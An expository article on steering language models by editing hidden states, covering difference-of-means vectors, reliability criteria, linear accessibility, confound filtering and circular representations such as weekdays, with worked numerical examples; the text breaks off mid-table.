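# Building neural networks with interpretable control points: concept directions by design and the reliability of steering

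## How steering works and what reliable means

Steering changes what a neural network does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters set by training. In a language model, this usually means adding a vector that stands for a concept a person can recognise, such as sarcasm or Mediterranean cooking. Adding the vector for sarcasm should make the text more sarcastic, and subtracting it should make the text less so. The established alternatives are prompting, which changes the input, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Steering needs far less computation than fine-tuning and, unlike prompting, has a numerical strength that a user can adjust.

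Researchers usually estimate the steering vector from a trained model. Steering then controls some concepts well but others weakly or not at all, which is one reason to train models with named control points from the start. Whether such models are easier to control depends on how an edit affects the model internally and on what "reliable" means.

### From one token to the next

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) follows the word "cat" through a transformer, the standard design. A tokenizer turns the word into an identification number, such as 1777, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses information from the other tokens in the text and adds its result to the vector, so the vector for "cat" differs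 between a text about lions and a text about Unix commands. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In GPT-2-XL, a small model used in early steering experiments, a hidden state has 1,600 numbers.

After the last layer comes the output layer, which has one row of weights, W_y, for every token y in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final hidden state h by that row, entry by entry, and summing gives the token's score, its logit:

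logit of y = h · W_y

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The model picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

The output layer is linear, so the effect of editing the final hidden state is known in advance. Adding a vector v changes the logit of y by exactly v · W_y. Most steering happens earlier, in the middle layers, so the edit must then pass through several nonlinear layers. How close the path through those layers is to linear predicts a good deal about whether steering works.

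### Making a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a very simple method. They ran a model separately on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. When they added the difference while the model continued "I hate you because", the model wrote a declaration of love. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

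One pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, one matching the behaviour of interest and one not, so that most of what the two texts had in common cancelled out. The general method, difference of means, takes the average hidden state over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it:

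v = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

Steering then replaces each hidden state h with h + αv, where α is the strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

Suppose a model's hidden states had only two numbers. Two texts about Mediterranean cooking give the states (3, 2) and (5, 0), with average (4, 1). Two texts about other cooking give (0, 2) and (2, 2), with average (1, 2). The steering vector is the first average minus the second, (3, −1). Suppose also that the vocabulary has two tokens, "olive" with output row (1, 0) and "butter" with output row (0, 1). The model is about to continue a recipe from the state (1, 2).

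| Strength | Hidden state | Logit of "olive" | Logit of "butter" | Probability of "olive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 1 | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | (7, 0) | 7 | 0 | 99.9% |

At strength 1, steering moves the state to the average for the Mediterranean texts. At strength 2, it moves the state beyond every state used in the estimate. In a real model, such a state can be off-distribution, meaning unlike any that the later layers processed in training, and the text tends to get worse. Panickssery and colleagues capped their steering strengths because both human readers and a GPT-4 grader found that quality dropped at larger ones.

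### Probes, sparse autoencoders and superposition

Difference of means is one of several ways to get a direction, a vector in the space of hidden states that stands for a concept. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts from a hidden state whether a concept is present. The weights of a linear probe also form a direction. The result depends heavily on how the trainer defines the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a model trained on games of Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not whether the model uses it to produce the output.

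A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. People or other models then label the directions by looking at the texts that activate them. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Chris Olah mentions a dictionary of 13 million features. It had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city, so he suspected that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

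A model can hold that many concepts in a few thousand numbers only if their directions overlap. In this arrangement, called superposition, the directions are almost perpendicular instead of exactly perpendicular, so concepts interfere with each other somewhat (*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, 2025). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of features a layer can store in linearly readable form grows exponentially with its number of neurons. Because the directions overlap, steering along one also pushes the model slightly along many others.

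### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these methods assume that concepts correspond to directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Olah breaks it into two parts. First, concepts combine by addition, so the hidden state for a sarcastic text about Mediterranean cooking is roughly a sarcasm vector plus a Mediterranean vector, plus whatever else the text contains. Second, length represents intensity, so a more sarcastic text has a longer sarcasm component in the same direction. Steering depends on both parts, because adding αv inserts a concept only if concepts add, and increasing α strengthens it only if length represents intensity.

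In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished the weak hypothesis that a network represents some concepts as directions from the strong hypothesis that it represents all or nearly all of them that way. Smith considered the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one speculative. Braun calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers because researchers have found concepts represented in other shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week.

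The weak form is of little help to someone who wants to steer a particular concept. Lee and colleagues point out that nothing can refute it, because any counterexample might fall outside the "some". They propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one concept and one set of inputs at a time. They also propose separating two questions that the literature often conflates: whether a linear map can read the concept from the hidden state, and whether changing the hidden state along that direction changes the output accordingly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had shown that the two properties go together under certain conditions, but their proof covers only the final hidden state, just before the output layer. Most steering takes place at the middle layers, where a direction that works well for reading a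 concept may still work poorly for steering it.

### What a reliable intervention has to do

A steering vector can raise the average amount of a concept and still be of little practical use. Reliability is better treated as several requirements, which a method can meet or fail independently.

The effect should have the intended sign on most inputs. Braun notes in a survey of earlier work that vectors with a positive average effect often have no effect on individual inputs, or have the opposite effect. Sometimes even the average effect is not the intended one. Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat towards corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction and change by its developers. Adding the vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, however, adding the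 vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. A drop of 0.03 on 50 questions is small, but adding the vector did not increase sycophancy as intended.

Increasing the steering strength should also produce more of the concept, at least over a useful range. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures this as a slope, the rate at which a behaviour changes as the strength rises, using only strengths below the point where the text degrades. Some of the extracted directions did not reliably change their target behaviour. The paper measures side effects by fitting the same slope to untargeted behaviours.

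Those side effects matter because a reliable edit leaves other behaviour and the fluency of the text unchanged. This is hard when directions are not perpendicular. Braun cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement, covering 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma 2 models. It tracked fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks alongside the target concept. Increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Choosing a strength therefore means trading one off against the other, and testing a method at a single strength shows only one point of that trade-off.

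An intervention that works on the prompts its designers had in mind should also work on new ones. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors which steered well on familiar prompts mostly worked on altered ones too, though less strongly on average. How steerable a behaviour was depended mostly on the dataset that defined it. Yang and colleagues tested English-language steering on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept often still appeared, but relevance to the instruction and fluency fell further than they had in English. A test that checked only for the concept would have counted this as a success.

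Finally, an edit should still work when combined with others, since a real application may want a reply that is concise, expert and in French. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second steering vector is (−1, 2). Adding both vectors at strength 1 to the state (1, 2) gives (3, 3), which ties "olive" and "butter", although the first vector alone had put "olive" far ahead. This conflict is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Here it is −0.71. *ORBIT* (2026) reports −0.45 between directions for a concise and an expert tone in one layer, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. Adding the first pair therefore partly cancels both, and adding the second pair overshoots.

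Experiments on combining steering vectors have produced conflicting results about how serious the problem is. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), every way of applying two vectors at once cut the expression of the traits by at least 15%, and one trait often crowded out the other. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), simple addition worked when each vector was applied at a suitable layer and strength and the vectors were close to perpendicular, but it became less reliable as their cosine similarity rose. Differences in the angles between vectors may explain much of the conflict. If so, a method that could guarantee perpendicular directions would have a real advantage.

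### Scoring concept and quality together

Most recent studies grade steered text with a judge model, a second language model that reads each reply and assigns marks. The common scheme goes back to Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods. Their judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporated the concept, for how well it addressed the instruction, and for fluency. A simpler version merges the last two into a single quality score from 0 to 2. The scheme then joins the concept score c and the quality score q by their harmonic mean:

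combined score = 2cq / (c + q)

A reply that scores 2 for concept and 0.5 for quality gets a combined score of 2 × 2 × 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.8, where an ordinary average would give 1.25. A zero on either side makes the combined score zero, so a method cannot do well by repeating the word "olive" or by producing good prose that ignores the concept. Guide Labs, which trains models with concepts built in, reports typical results in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, using 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Without steering, the concept score was 0.015 and the quality score 1.633, for a combined score of 0.029. With steering, they were 0.783 and 1.371, for a combined score of 0.997.

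Published scores are hard to compare, even though they share a scale. The Guide Labs figures match a harmonic mean of the two averages, whereas Yang and colleagues combine the scores for each reply before averaging. The order can change the result substantially. Suppose one reply is full of the concept but unreadable (2 and 0), and another is well written but off the concept (0 and 2). Averaging first gives 1 for each score and a combined score of 1. Combining first gives 0, which is more accurate because neither reply is good. Studies also use different judge models and choose the steering strength differently. Wu and colleagues picked the best strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, while Yang and colleagues picked it on the full set and acknowledged that this may inflate their scores.

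The combined score also covers only part of reliability. It doesn't measure jailbreaks, bias or other behaviours outside the scored reply, and an average over prompts can hide inputs on which the vector made the reply worse. Some studies report the components separately when they are examining the trade-off between them. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which studies control trained into a model during pretraining, does this for attacks that try to remove the concept, to show how much fluency the attacker has to give up.

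### Found directions and built-in control points

Every vector so far was found by taking a trained model and estimating from its hidden states where a concept might lie. Training did not require the model to keep that concept on one direction, keep it separate from other concepts, or respond sensibly when steered along it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the underlying weakness of explaining models after the fact. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, with a layer of concepts between the transformer and the output layer, so that the concepts contribute directly to the logits and a user can raise or lower one by name.

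A built-in control point is a variable that the architecture or training places in a model so that people can read and change it. Its location and intended meaning are known in advance, so people don't have to search for it. However, the variable must actually represent what it was intended to represent. A variable labeled "sarcasm" may also carry other information, and the network may learn to produce sarcasm by another route, in which case setting the variable to zero will leave the text as sarcastic as before.

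## How steering depends on a linear path to the output

### Projecting a vector through the output layer

Because each layer of a transformer adds its result to the hidden state, a vector d added at layer 10 is still part of the final hidden state, together with any changes that d caused in the results of later layers. Multiplying by the output row W_y gives the effect on the logit of token y:

change in logit of y = d · W_y + (changes in later layers' results) · W_y

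The first term is the vector's direct effect, and anyone with the model's weights can compute it without running the model. The second term is the indirect effect, which depends on what the later layers do. If they respond in proportion to d, the indirect effect is linear too, and doubling the steering strength doubles the total effect.

A concept can be easy to read from the hidden state and still have no direct effect on the output. Suppose the recipe model from the earlier example had a third number in its hidden states, with output rows (1, 0, 0) for "olive" and (0, 1, 0) for "butter". In texts about Mediterranean cooking the first and third numbers are both 4, and in other texts they are both 1. A probe that uses either number alone classifies every text correctly. Steering from the state (1, 2, 1) nevertheless gives very different results for the two directions:

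| Vector added | Hidden state | Logit of "olive" | Logit of "butter" | Probability of "olive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| (3, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| (0, 0, 3) | (1, 2, 4) | 1 | 2 | 27% |

The vector (0, 0, 3) doesn't change either logit directly because its dot product with each output row is zero, but it could still affect them through a later layer. If that layer added half of the third number to the first, the vector would raise the logit of "olive" by 1.5. If the layer instead added only the amount by which the third number exceeded 5, the vector would have no effect at strength 1, where the third number is 4, but would raise the logit by 2 at strength 2, where the third number is 7.

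Real models also rescale the final hidden state to a standard size just before the output layer. The effect of d then depends on the size of the rest of the state, so even the direct effect is only approximately linear.

### Linear accessibility

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested how far the direct effect alone predicts whether steering works. Write C for the last two operations in the model, the rescaling and the output layer. Billa's argument is that

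C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so the tokens with the highest scores in C(d) are the ones that steering will favour. If the target token is among them, its probability should rise. If C(d) favours unrelated tokens, the result is unpredictable. The approximation leaves out the indirect effect. It also says little about the size of the change, since the rescaling makes C(d) the same for d and 2d.

To turn this into a measurement, Billa used the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that applies C to the hidden states of earlier layers as if they were final. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", a layer passes if "France" gets the highest score in the whole vocabulary. The share of a concept's prompts that pass is its linear accessibility at that layer, and computing it requires no training. (In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the same term has a less demanding meaning: that some linear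 probe can read the feature.)

Billa built 25 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, with about 88 prompts for each answer and the same style of template throughout. At every layer, Billa computed a difference-of-means vector, added it to the prompts that had the other answer, and recorded the rise in the probability of the target token. Of the 25 pairs, 24 gave usable steering results. These are five of them on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers:

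| Pair | Highest linear accessibility | Largest rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| positive / negative | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| ancient / modern | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Concepts with higher accessibility generally steered better, with a Spearman's ρ between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated). They also tended to produce more of the intended effect for each unit of disturbance on 50 unrelated prompts, with ρ around 0.64 on the three models tested. The even/odd pair was an exception. Its accessibility was moderate, but when Billa projected the steering vector through the output layer, "odd" ranked below 13,000th of about 256,000 tokens. The hidden states often favoured the right answer, but the steering vector,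 which is the difference between their averages, did not.

Part of the overall correlation is trivial, because a concept with no accessibility usually has no steering effect either. Among the 9 to 14 pairs per model with accessibility above 0.1, ρ fell to 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. On Pythia and Gemma, accessibility is therefore better for ruling concepts out than for ranking the rest. Accessibility also failed to predict steerability across a more varied set of concepts, including arithmetic and geography, which differed in their prompts and number of possible answers (ρ = 0.18, not statistically significant). Billa designed the matched pairs to remove those differences, so the high correlations apply to concepts tested in the same way.

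Accessibility measured on Gemma-2-2B also predicted steering effects on other models, with ρ = 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B and ρ = 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well. Someone could therefore screen concepts on a small model before steering a large one, although the concepts near zero inflate these correlations too.

### Concepts present in the middle layers that do not steer

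The layer mattered as much as the concept. On Gemma-2-2B, Billa examined five larger groups of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word transformations and analogies. Linear accessibility was zero for all five up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct each hidden state before it went through the output layer. By layer 11, this probe recovered the right token for most prompts about sequences, geography and arithmetic. Yet steering at layer 13 raised the probability of the target token by only 0.006 for arithmetic and 0.000 for the other four groups. Steering at the layer with the highest accessibility raised it by 0.157 for sequences and 0.239 for arithmetic, but by only 0.003 for geography. In a separate demonstration, Billa added a vector for changing London into Paris. Adding it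 at layer 22 made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13 did not change the answer.

Billa draws three conclusions from these results. If even the nonlinear probe cannot recover a concept at some layer, no method will steer it there. If the probe succeeds but accessibility is low, difference of means will fail. A sparse autoencoder might still find a usable direction in that case, but Billa did not test this. If accessibility is high, difference of means should be enough.

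The evidence that the concepts were already present in the middle layers is weaker than the evidence that steering failed there. On geography, the nonlinear probe eventually reached 100% accuracy while the model answered only 60% of the prompts correctly, so the probe probably learned some of the answers during its own training. Billa also reports that a linear probe reached more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering had no effect. If that probe separated prompts with the target answer from all the others, as the description suggests, it could have scored 88 to 99% by always predicting "other", because target prompts were rare. In some cases, the middle layers may not have contained the information yet.

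Steering from the middle layers can also work well. Turner and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues steered sentiment and assistant behaviour from well before the final layers. In Billa's own experiment on a 16-layer Llama model, steering refusal worked from layer 8 onwards. A tendency to refuse affects many possible words, and later layers can express it differently for different prompts. The answer "France" is a single token, and the model may settle on it only near the end. Linear accessibility is therefore a better guide to steering factual completions than to steering tone, style or behaviour.

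### Agreement and separation among the examples

A behaviour such as sycophancy has no single correct token to look for in the output layer, so researchers have instead looked for signs that steering will be unreliable in the hidden states used to build the vector. Braun studied 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. Following the method of Panickssery and colleagues, Braun computed a difference vector between the two answers to each question and averaged these to get the steering vector.

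Braun found two predictors of reliable steering, agreement and separation. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual difference vectors and the steering vector. Separation is the distance between the two classes along the steering direction, relative to the spread within each class. Braun also compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, which suggests that there is no single correct direction. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others.

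Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets: 26 on personas, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. They built each vector from half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. Their measure of steerability was the slope of the logit difference between the matching and the non-matching answer as the strength rose. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

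signal-to-noise = (length of steering vector)² / (variance within class 1 + variance within class 2)

In the two-dimensional recipe example, the Mediterranean texts were (3, 2) and (5, 0), the others were (0, 2) and (2, 2), and the steering vector was (3, −1). The variances of the two numbers add up to 2 in the first class and 1 in the second, so the ratio of the steering vector's squared length to the total variance is 10/3, or about 3.3. Pairing the texts in order gives difference vectors of (3, 0) and (3, −2), whose cosine similarities with the steering vector are 0.95 and 0.96. Both measures suggest that steering should work.

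Across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, and at 0.69 to 0.82 within single models. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the layer or the dataset. Agreement correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. The intrinsic dimension of the difference vectors, an estimate of how many independent ways they vary, was a poor predictor, at 0.16 to 0.39. The evaluation covered only multiple-choice questions and did not check whether steered text remained fluent.

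They then tested what the ratio detects, using artificial hidden states with a known concept direction. Each state was a random amount of that direction plus a random selection of other features. The ratio correlated strongly with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction (ρ = 0.91). It correlated weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33) and had almost no correlation with how much the features' directions overlapped (−0.01). In this setting, a low ratio mainly indicates a badly estimated direction.

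### Why the same vector works on one input and not on the next

In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that some behaviours hardly respond to steering. They also found that steering can fail or have the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs, even when the average result is good. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the same observation, because if a concept had a single global direction, steering should have much the same effect on every sample.

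If the later layers applied the same linear map to every input, steering would have no average effect on multiple-choice datasets where A is the matching answer to half of the questions and B to the other half. Apart from the final rescaling, the steering vector would change the logits of A and B each by a fixed amount, whatever the question. A vector that favours A would therefore help on half of the questions and do equal harm on the rest. Steering does work on many such datasets, so the later layers must combine the vector with the question in a way that makes its effect on each letter depend on what the letter stands for. The path to the output can be roughly linear in the strength of the edit for any one question, but it must differ between questions.

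Reversed signs can have more than one cause. The later layers may respond differently to the vector in different contexts, or the vector may contain a leftover bias toward the letter A, which pushes the wrong way whenever the matching answer is B. The second cause does not require nonlinearity, and better-balanced examples would remove it.

Billa classified the failures on individual prompts in three of the larger sets. In 30 to 90% of these failures, depending on the set, the prompt's hidden state pointed away from the steering direction, which Billa attributes to missing knowledge in the model. Another 10 to 27% occurred where small random changes to the hidden state caused large changes in the logits, so any edit there would have been hard to control.

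### Poor geometry or a poor estimate

Braun concludes that steering vectors fail because a single direction is too simple to approximate many behaviours. If that is right, better data will not help much, and the intervention needs a different form, such as a curve or a direction that changes with steering strength. But in Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial experiment, the concept was a single direction by construction, and noisy examples alone produced weak agreement and poor separation. These results can therefore occur either because a concept has no single direction or because the researcher has estimated its direction badly.

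One way to tell these apart is to keep adding one fixed vector at one layer but change how that vector is estimated. If steering improves, the old estimate was at fault. Even when concepts are perfectly linear, the choice of estimator is not obvious, because the best vector for reading a concept may not be the best for steering it. Suppose a hidden state is m·(1, 0) + f·(1, 1), where m is the amount of Mediterranean cooking and f the amount of formality. The first number minus the second always equals m, so the direction (1, −1) reads the concept perfectly. However, adding (1, −1) to the state raises m by 2 and lowers f by 1. The right vector for steering is (1, 0), which changes only m. In a LessWrong discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one participant noted that the best vector for reading and the most precise one for steering coincide only if the features'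 directions are perpendicular. This may partly explain why difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues but did much worse than prompting at producing them.

Difference of means has a further weakness. It picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts on average. If most of the Mediterranean examples happen to be travel writing, the vector also stands for travel writing. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, developed a method to filter out such confounds by using examples of many other concepts. It has three steps:

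1. Average the hidden states for each concept, then average those averages to get a common centre. Subtract the centre from the target concept's average to get a first estimate, δ.
2. Score every possible direction by how far the target's texts spread from the centre along it, minus r times the average spread of the other concepts' texts. The spread is the mean squared distance, and r sets how heavily to penalise shared variation.
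3. Keep the k perpendicular directions with the highest scores and remove the rest of δ.

The method computes A = S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts), where each S is a matrix describing a concept's spread in all directions, and projects δ onto the k leading eigenvectors of A. For example, suppose the first number in a hidden state reflects the concept, the second reflects the topic, and δ is (3, 3). Suppose also that the target's texts vary around their average independently on the two numbers, with a variance of 1 on each. Their spread measured from the centre is then 3² + 1 = 10 on each number, and the average product of the two numbers is 3 × 3 = 9. If the other concepts have a spread of 1 on the first number and 25 on the second, with an average product of 0, then for r = 1, A has the rows (9, 9) and (9, −15), and its leading eigenvector points along (3, 1). Keeping only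 that direction (k = 1) changes δ to (3.6, 1.2), making the concept part three times as large as the topic part. With r = 10, the result is about (3.1, 0.1), which almost removes the topic.

Xenos and colleagues then deliberately introduced a confound. They sorted the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed set, the unfiltered vector δ's combined AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.85. The filtered vector scored 0.543 on the same set, with a similarity of 0.07. When the researchers used the topic labels to subtract the topic direction from the unfiltered vector, its score rose to 0.583. Since the model, the concepts and the form of the edit stayed the same, the experiment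 shows that a badly estimated direction can cause steering to fail.

The choice of estimator also made a large difference outside the planted test. The following scores are for Gemma-2-9B. The first four methods add a single vector with identical code and differ only in how they compute the vector. The last three use other kinds of edit.

| Method | What it does | AxBench (0 to 2) | Emotions (0 to 100) |
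|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | adds the difference between class averages | 0.48 | 78.9 |
| RepE | adds the main direction of the target texts' offset from the other class | 0.44 | 78.4 |
| Principal components | adds a vector based on the target texts' own main directions of variation | 0.53 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive covariance | adds the filtered vector | 0.84 | 89.4 |
| Linear-AcT | rescales and shifts each number, at several layers | 0.48 | 51.6 |
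| Spectral editing | projects the state towards the target class | 0.24 | 24.8 |
| Angular steering | rotates the state within a plane | 0.25 | 27.2 |

Contrastive covariance steering beat every other activation-based method on all three models and all four sets of tasks in the study. It had a tuning advantage because the researchers chose k and r separately for each concept, but with both fixed at default values, it still scored 0.70 on AxBench with Gemma and led in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Ratings by 23 people put the five methods they compared in the same order as the judge model had. Its lead over difference of means widened during long conversations on Qwen3-8B. With the filtered vector, the share of replies that were both on-concept and fluent fell from 93% at the start to 80% after 20 turns. With difference of means, the share fell from 36% to 10%, largely because the model began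 to repeat itself.

The filtered vectors also have a clearer direct effect on the output. For the concept of date-related programming in Qwen3-8B, the difference-of-means vector most favoured words for negotiations, conditions and interests, while the filtered vector favoured code for handling dates and times. Xenos and colleagues chose this as one of two illustrations, so it does not show how often filtering has this effect. It suggests, though, that some vectors have a poor projection because of confounds in the examples, and that the concept itself may be better aligned with the output than the unfiltered vector is. The same study steered Llama-3.1-8B successfully at layer 15 of 32, well before the last quarter of the network, where Billa found that factual answers become accessible. For open-ended concepts, much of the effect must therefore still pass through later layers.

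A vector that steers well need not describe the concept well. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts, across four steering methods and five layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. Features labelled with the target concept appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was no better than chance. The vectors may work through associated features, such as those for words that often accompany the concept, or the autoencoders' labelled features may not be the ones the model uses. Either way, successful steering does not establish where the model represents a concept.

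### From correlation to design

In these studies, steering works better when a concept has a clean direction that is well aligned with the output. These results are correlations across concepts in models that nobody trained to have such directions, so they don't show that training a model to have them would make it easy to steer. A third factor could produce both the clean direction and the good steering. In Billa's data, one candidate is how well the model has learned the material. On Gemma-2-2B, linear accessibility ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts that the model answered correctly and from 0 to 0.17 on prompts that it got wrong. A concept that appears often and consistently in the training text might end up with both a clean direction and later layers that respond to it appropriately. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that an unknown third variable could also explain their correlation.

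Even if a concept is forced onto a direction, the later layers might produce it from other information in the hidden state. In the recipe example, the third number identified every Mediterranean text but had no effect on the word "olive". The planted-topic experiment is causal, but it changed the estimate rather than the model. To find out whether imposed linearity improves steering, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the constraint and apply the same edits to both.

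## Concepts that a single direction does not capture

Training a model to confine a concept to one direction makes sense only if the concept varies along a line. Sarcasm plausibly does, because a text can be more or less sarcastic. But the days of the week form a cycle, so arranging them along a line separates at least one pair of neighbouring days, such as Sunday and Monday.

### The ring of weekdays

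Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found this using sparse autoencoders in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped dictionary directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt hidden states from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In layer 7 of GPT-2-small, one group produced the seven days in calendar order around a circle, and other groups did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. Their edits to the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

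To distinguish a ring from two ordinary directions plotted together, Engels and colleagues call a feature with several numbers reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for instance, could vary independently, and two dog breeds might never occur together. A ring cannot be split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, a point whose first coordinate is 0.62 must have a second coordinate of 0.78 or −0.78. The ring still lies in a plane, so a linear map with two outputs can recover it, and Engels and colleagues consider it linear in that sense.

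However, adding a vector works badly on a ring. If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at 51°, Wednesday at 103° and Thursday at 154°, then Monday is the point (1, 0) and Thursday is (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint between them, (0.05, 0.22), is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, and no day lies near it. The table compares the straight line from Monday to Thursday with the path around the ring.

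| Share of the way | Straight line: length | Straight line: angle | Ring: length | Ring: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0° | 1 | 0° |
| 25% | 0.54 | 12° | 1 | 39° |
| 50% | 0.22 | 77° | 1 | 77° |
| 75% | 0.54 | 143° | 1 | 116° |
| 100% | 1 | 154° | 1 | 154° |

The straight line passes the angles of Tuesday and Wednesday near its midpoint, where it is only about 0.25 from the origin, while both days are at distance 1.

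A single vector also can't represent "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle. Its angle is 136°, so the state has moved back towards Wednesday. Averaging the steps over all seven days doesn't help, because they form a closed loop and add up to zero. Moving every day forward by one requires rotating the plane by 51°, which is a linear operation but not the addition of a fixed vector.

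### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved steering paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 hidden states for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the hidden state with 50 successive points, either on the straight line between the two days' averages or on the curve. At each point, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the seven days.

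Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

They repeated the experiment with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, and measured how unnatural the outputs were. To do this, they fitted a second curve, through the probability distributions that the model produces without steering, and added up the distances from each steered distribution along the path to the nearest point on that curve. Lower totals mean more natural outputs. They also checked whether distances between hidden states matched distances between the corresponding outputs.

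| Concept | Unnaturalness, straight line | Unnaturalness, curve | Match with output distances, straight line | Match with output distances, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
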